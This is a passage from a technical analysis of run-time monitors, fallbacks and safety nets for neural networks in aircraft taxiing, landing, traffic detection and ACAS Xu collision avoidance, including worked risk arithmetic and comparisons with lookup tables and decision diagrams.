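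These demonstrations did not measure a failure rate. They matter for unspecified behaviour because the engineers could limit the aircraft's position without mentioning sunlight or shadows. A monitor of this kind could therefore stop the taxiing network that followed a shadow, even if nobody had noticed the shadow.

Later work has gone beyond these tests. In 2022, Cofer's group reported a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance (cited in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). At NASA's Ames Research Center, He and Schumann combined run-time monitoring of a centreline-tracking network with a statistical analysis designed to help meet EASA's objectives.

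### How much risk a monitor removes

If a network makes a dangerous error on 1 landing in 1,000 and its monitor misses 1 per cent of errors, multiplying the two gives 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one uncaught error in 100,000 landings. The full formula is

P(uncaught error) = P(error) × P(miss | error)

The last term is the probability that the monitor misses an error on a landing where the network makes one. It may be much higher than the miss rate in the monitor's own tests, because the conditions that cause the network's error may also cause the monitor to miss it.

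For example, a monitor that uses the same camera might miss half of the network's errors in low sun but only 1 per cent of the rest. If a tenth of the network's errors occur in low sun, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. The rate of uncaught errors is then 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, nearly six times the first estimate. If the network and the monitor always fail together, the monitor catches nothing and the rate remains 10⁻³. In the taxiing demonstration, dirt on the lens could affect both the network and the vision monitor, but not the GPS monitor.

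Testing the network and its monitor together does not reduce the amount of testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of errors, an applicant would need to see it catch about 300 errors without missing any. At one error per 1,000 landings, that would take about 300,000 landings, the same number needed to show a rate below 10⁻⁵ per landing directly, without considering the monitor.

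A monitor saves effort only if engineers can gather evidence about it without waiting for the network to fail. For a monitor that enforces a position limit, they can feed the steering any wrong value in a simulator, or prove that braking starts early enough whatever the network does. For a monitor that examines images, they would need a large collection of images that fool the network, which they do not have.

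False alarms also matter, so the table shows 100,000 landings with the original figures and a false alarm on 1 per cent of the landings that would have gone well.

| | Monitor triggers | Monitor does not trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Network makes a dangerous error | 99 | 1 |
| Network performs acceptably | 999 | 98,901 |

In 100,000 landings, the fallback takes over 1,098 times, and 91 per cent of those takeovers are unnecessary. If the fallback is to abandon the landing and climb away, and one in 1,000 of these manoeuvres goes dangerously wrong, it adds about 1.1 dangerous events to the one uncaught error. For a major failure condition and one landing per two-hour flight, the limit is 2 in 100,000 landings. The uncaught error alone would be within the limit, but the total of 2.1 exceeds it.

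*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* judges monitors by three measures: the share of dangerous images they reject, the share of dangerous images they accept, and the share of safe images they reject. With a stricter threshold, a monitor usually rejects more dangerous images and accepts fewer, but it also rejects more safe ones. An applicant who reports only the share of errors caught leaves out part of the risk.

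### When there is no safe place to switch to

A taxiing aircraft is an easy case for a fallback because it can brake. But Cima and colleagues object that an aircraft stopped on a runway may be in the way of one that is landing. They think finding a safe recovery may be the most challenging part of the operation.

A landing system's fallback depends on how much time is left. The example ODD for runway detection ends 0.08 nautical miles from the aiming point, about two seconds away at 70 metres per second. If the images became inconsistent there, a monitor that waits for two seconds of inconsistency would give its warning only as the aircraft reached the aiming point. There are even fewer options after touchdown. If a monitor switches off a network that is steering the aircraft along the runway, a pilot or another system has to take over at once.

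If the aircraft stays near the limit, control may switch back and forth between the network and the fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues require designers to prevent this. One solution is to take control from the network when the aircraft is 3 metres from the centreline and return it only when the aircraft is within 1 metre. The system also needs a clear rule for which monitor decides when several disagree.

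The best available fallback may be a person who takes over. For a traffic detector that advises a pilot, Cima and colleagues rate a loss of the function as minor if the system warns the crew, and as hazardous if it gives no warning and another aircraft poses a threat. On a fully autonomous aircraft with a threat nearby, they rate the loss as hazardous with a warning and catastrophic without one. A monitor therefore reduces the severity in both cases, but without a pilot even a detected failure remains hazardous.

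### Are safe limits easier to specify than the task?

One objection to monitoring is that it only moves the specification problem, because engineers who cannot write down what a runway looks like must now write down what an error looks like. Cofer raises the same concern in the slides, asking whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network.

Monitoring and a fallback can contain unspecified behaviour during taxiing. "Stay within 8 metres of the centreline" is a complete and testable requirement, unlike "recognise the centreline". The limit comes from the width of the pavement, and a GPS receiver and a map are enough to check it. This trusted source only has to be accurate enough to detect when the aircraft is nearing the limit. If it were good enough to replace the network, the network would add little.

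Traffic detection has no such shortcut. The danger is that the network misses an aircraft, and a monitor could catch that error only by detecting the aircraft itself. Radio signals help if the other aircraft transmits its position, but the camera is most valuable for aircraft that do not. Cima and colleagues conclude that once a monitor is complex enough to find such faults, putting that complexity into the main function would probably make the system more reliable.

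Monitoring and a fallback can therefore contain unspecified behaviour when engineers can measure its harmful effects independently, such as leaving a taxiway or flying out of a permitted area. This approach fails for many perception tasks. Even for taxiing, each monitored limit covers only one kind of harm. An aircraft that stays on the centreline can still hit a parked vehicle, and detecting the vehicle requires another monitor.

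### Safety nets for collision avoidance

Where a complete reference exists, engineers can find the network's errors before the aircraft flies. Christensen and colleagues did this for their compressed collision-avoidance tables, and they call the combination of networks and stored corrections a safety net. Their two systems are simplified, openly available versions of the real ones. One advises turns, and the other advises climbs and descents. The method has three steps:

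1. Train the networks on every entry of the reference tables. Memorising the data does no harm here, since there are no other entries to generalise to.
2. Compare the networks with every entry and save each wrong one, with the right advice, in a correction table.
3. In operation, round the current situation to the nearest entry. If it is in the correction table, use the stored advice. Otherwise use the network's.

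| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries in the reference tables | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections needed | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the correction tables | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

On a desktop processor, each answer takes less than 50 millionths of a second on average, while the real systems update their advice about once a second. The choice of network affects only the size of the result, because a worse network needs a larger correction table.

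Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of EASA's objectives by construction, including the one for a generalisation bound, because the error over all entries is zero. That is correct for the entries, but real encounters fall between them, and rounding can matter. The horizontal system uses 41 bearings, which are 9° apart if they are evenly spaced, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5°, or almost 1,600 feet to the side at a distance of 20,000 feet. The original systems avoid these shifts by interpolating between entries. The earlier safety net for ACAS Xu, which relied on formal analysis of 304,000 boxes, gave a stronger guarantee because it also covered the situations between entries.

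The horizontal version also fixes both aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries for each network, compared with 53,792 in theirs. At the same error rate, each network would need about 4 million corrections. Even in the compact format they propose, at 13 bytes each, the corrections for 40 networks would take more than 2 gigabytes, about as much as the table the networks were meant to replace.

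The networks may also be least accurate where accuracy matters most, when the aircraft needs to turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 original ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of entries that advise no action, but on only 57 to 70 per cent of those that advise a turn. Overall agreement can still be high. For example, if 95 per cent of entries advise no action, a network that matches 98 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest agrees with the tables on 96 per cent of all entries.

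Boniol and colleagues suggest doing without the network. They turn each table into a decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches are stored only once. The diagram gives the same advice as the table for every entry and takes up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes per table, compared with their estimate of at least 65 for a network and its safety net. It keeps only the best advice, not the scores behind it, so it cannot handle encounters with several aircraft at once. The same limitation seems to apply to Christensen and colleagues' final networks, which they trained to pick the best advice without reproducing the scores. If a function has a complete reference table, an applicant should first have to explain why it needs a network.

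A safety net that copies the tables exactly also copies any faults in them. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against the ten properties that researchers had earlier tried to prove about the networks, and four of the properties failed for at least one table. Engineers would have to decide in each case whether the table is wrong or the property is too strict.
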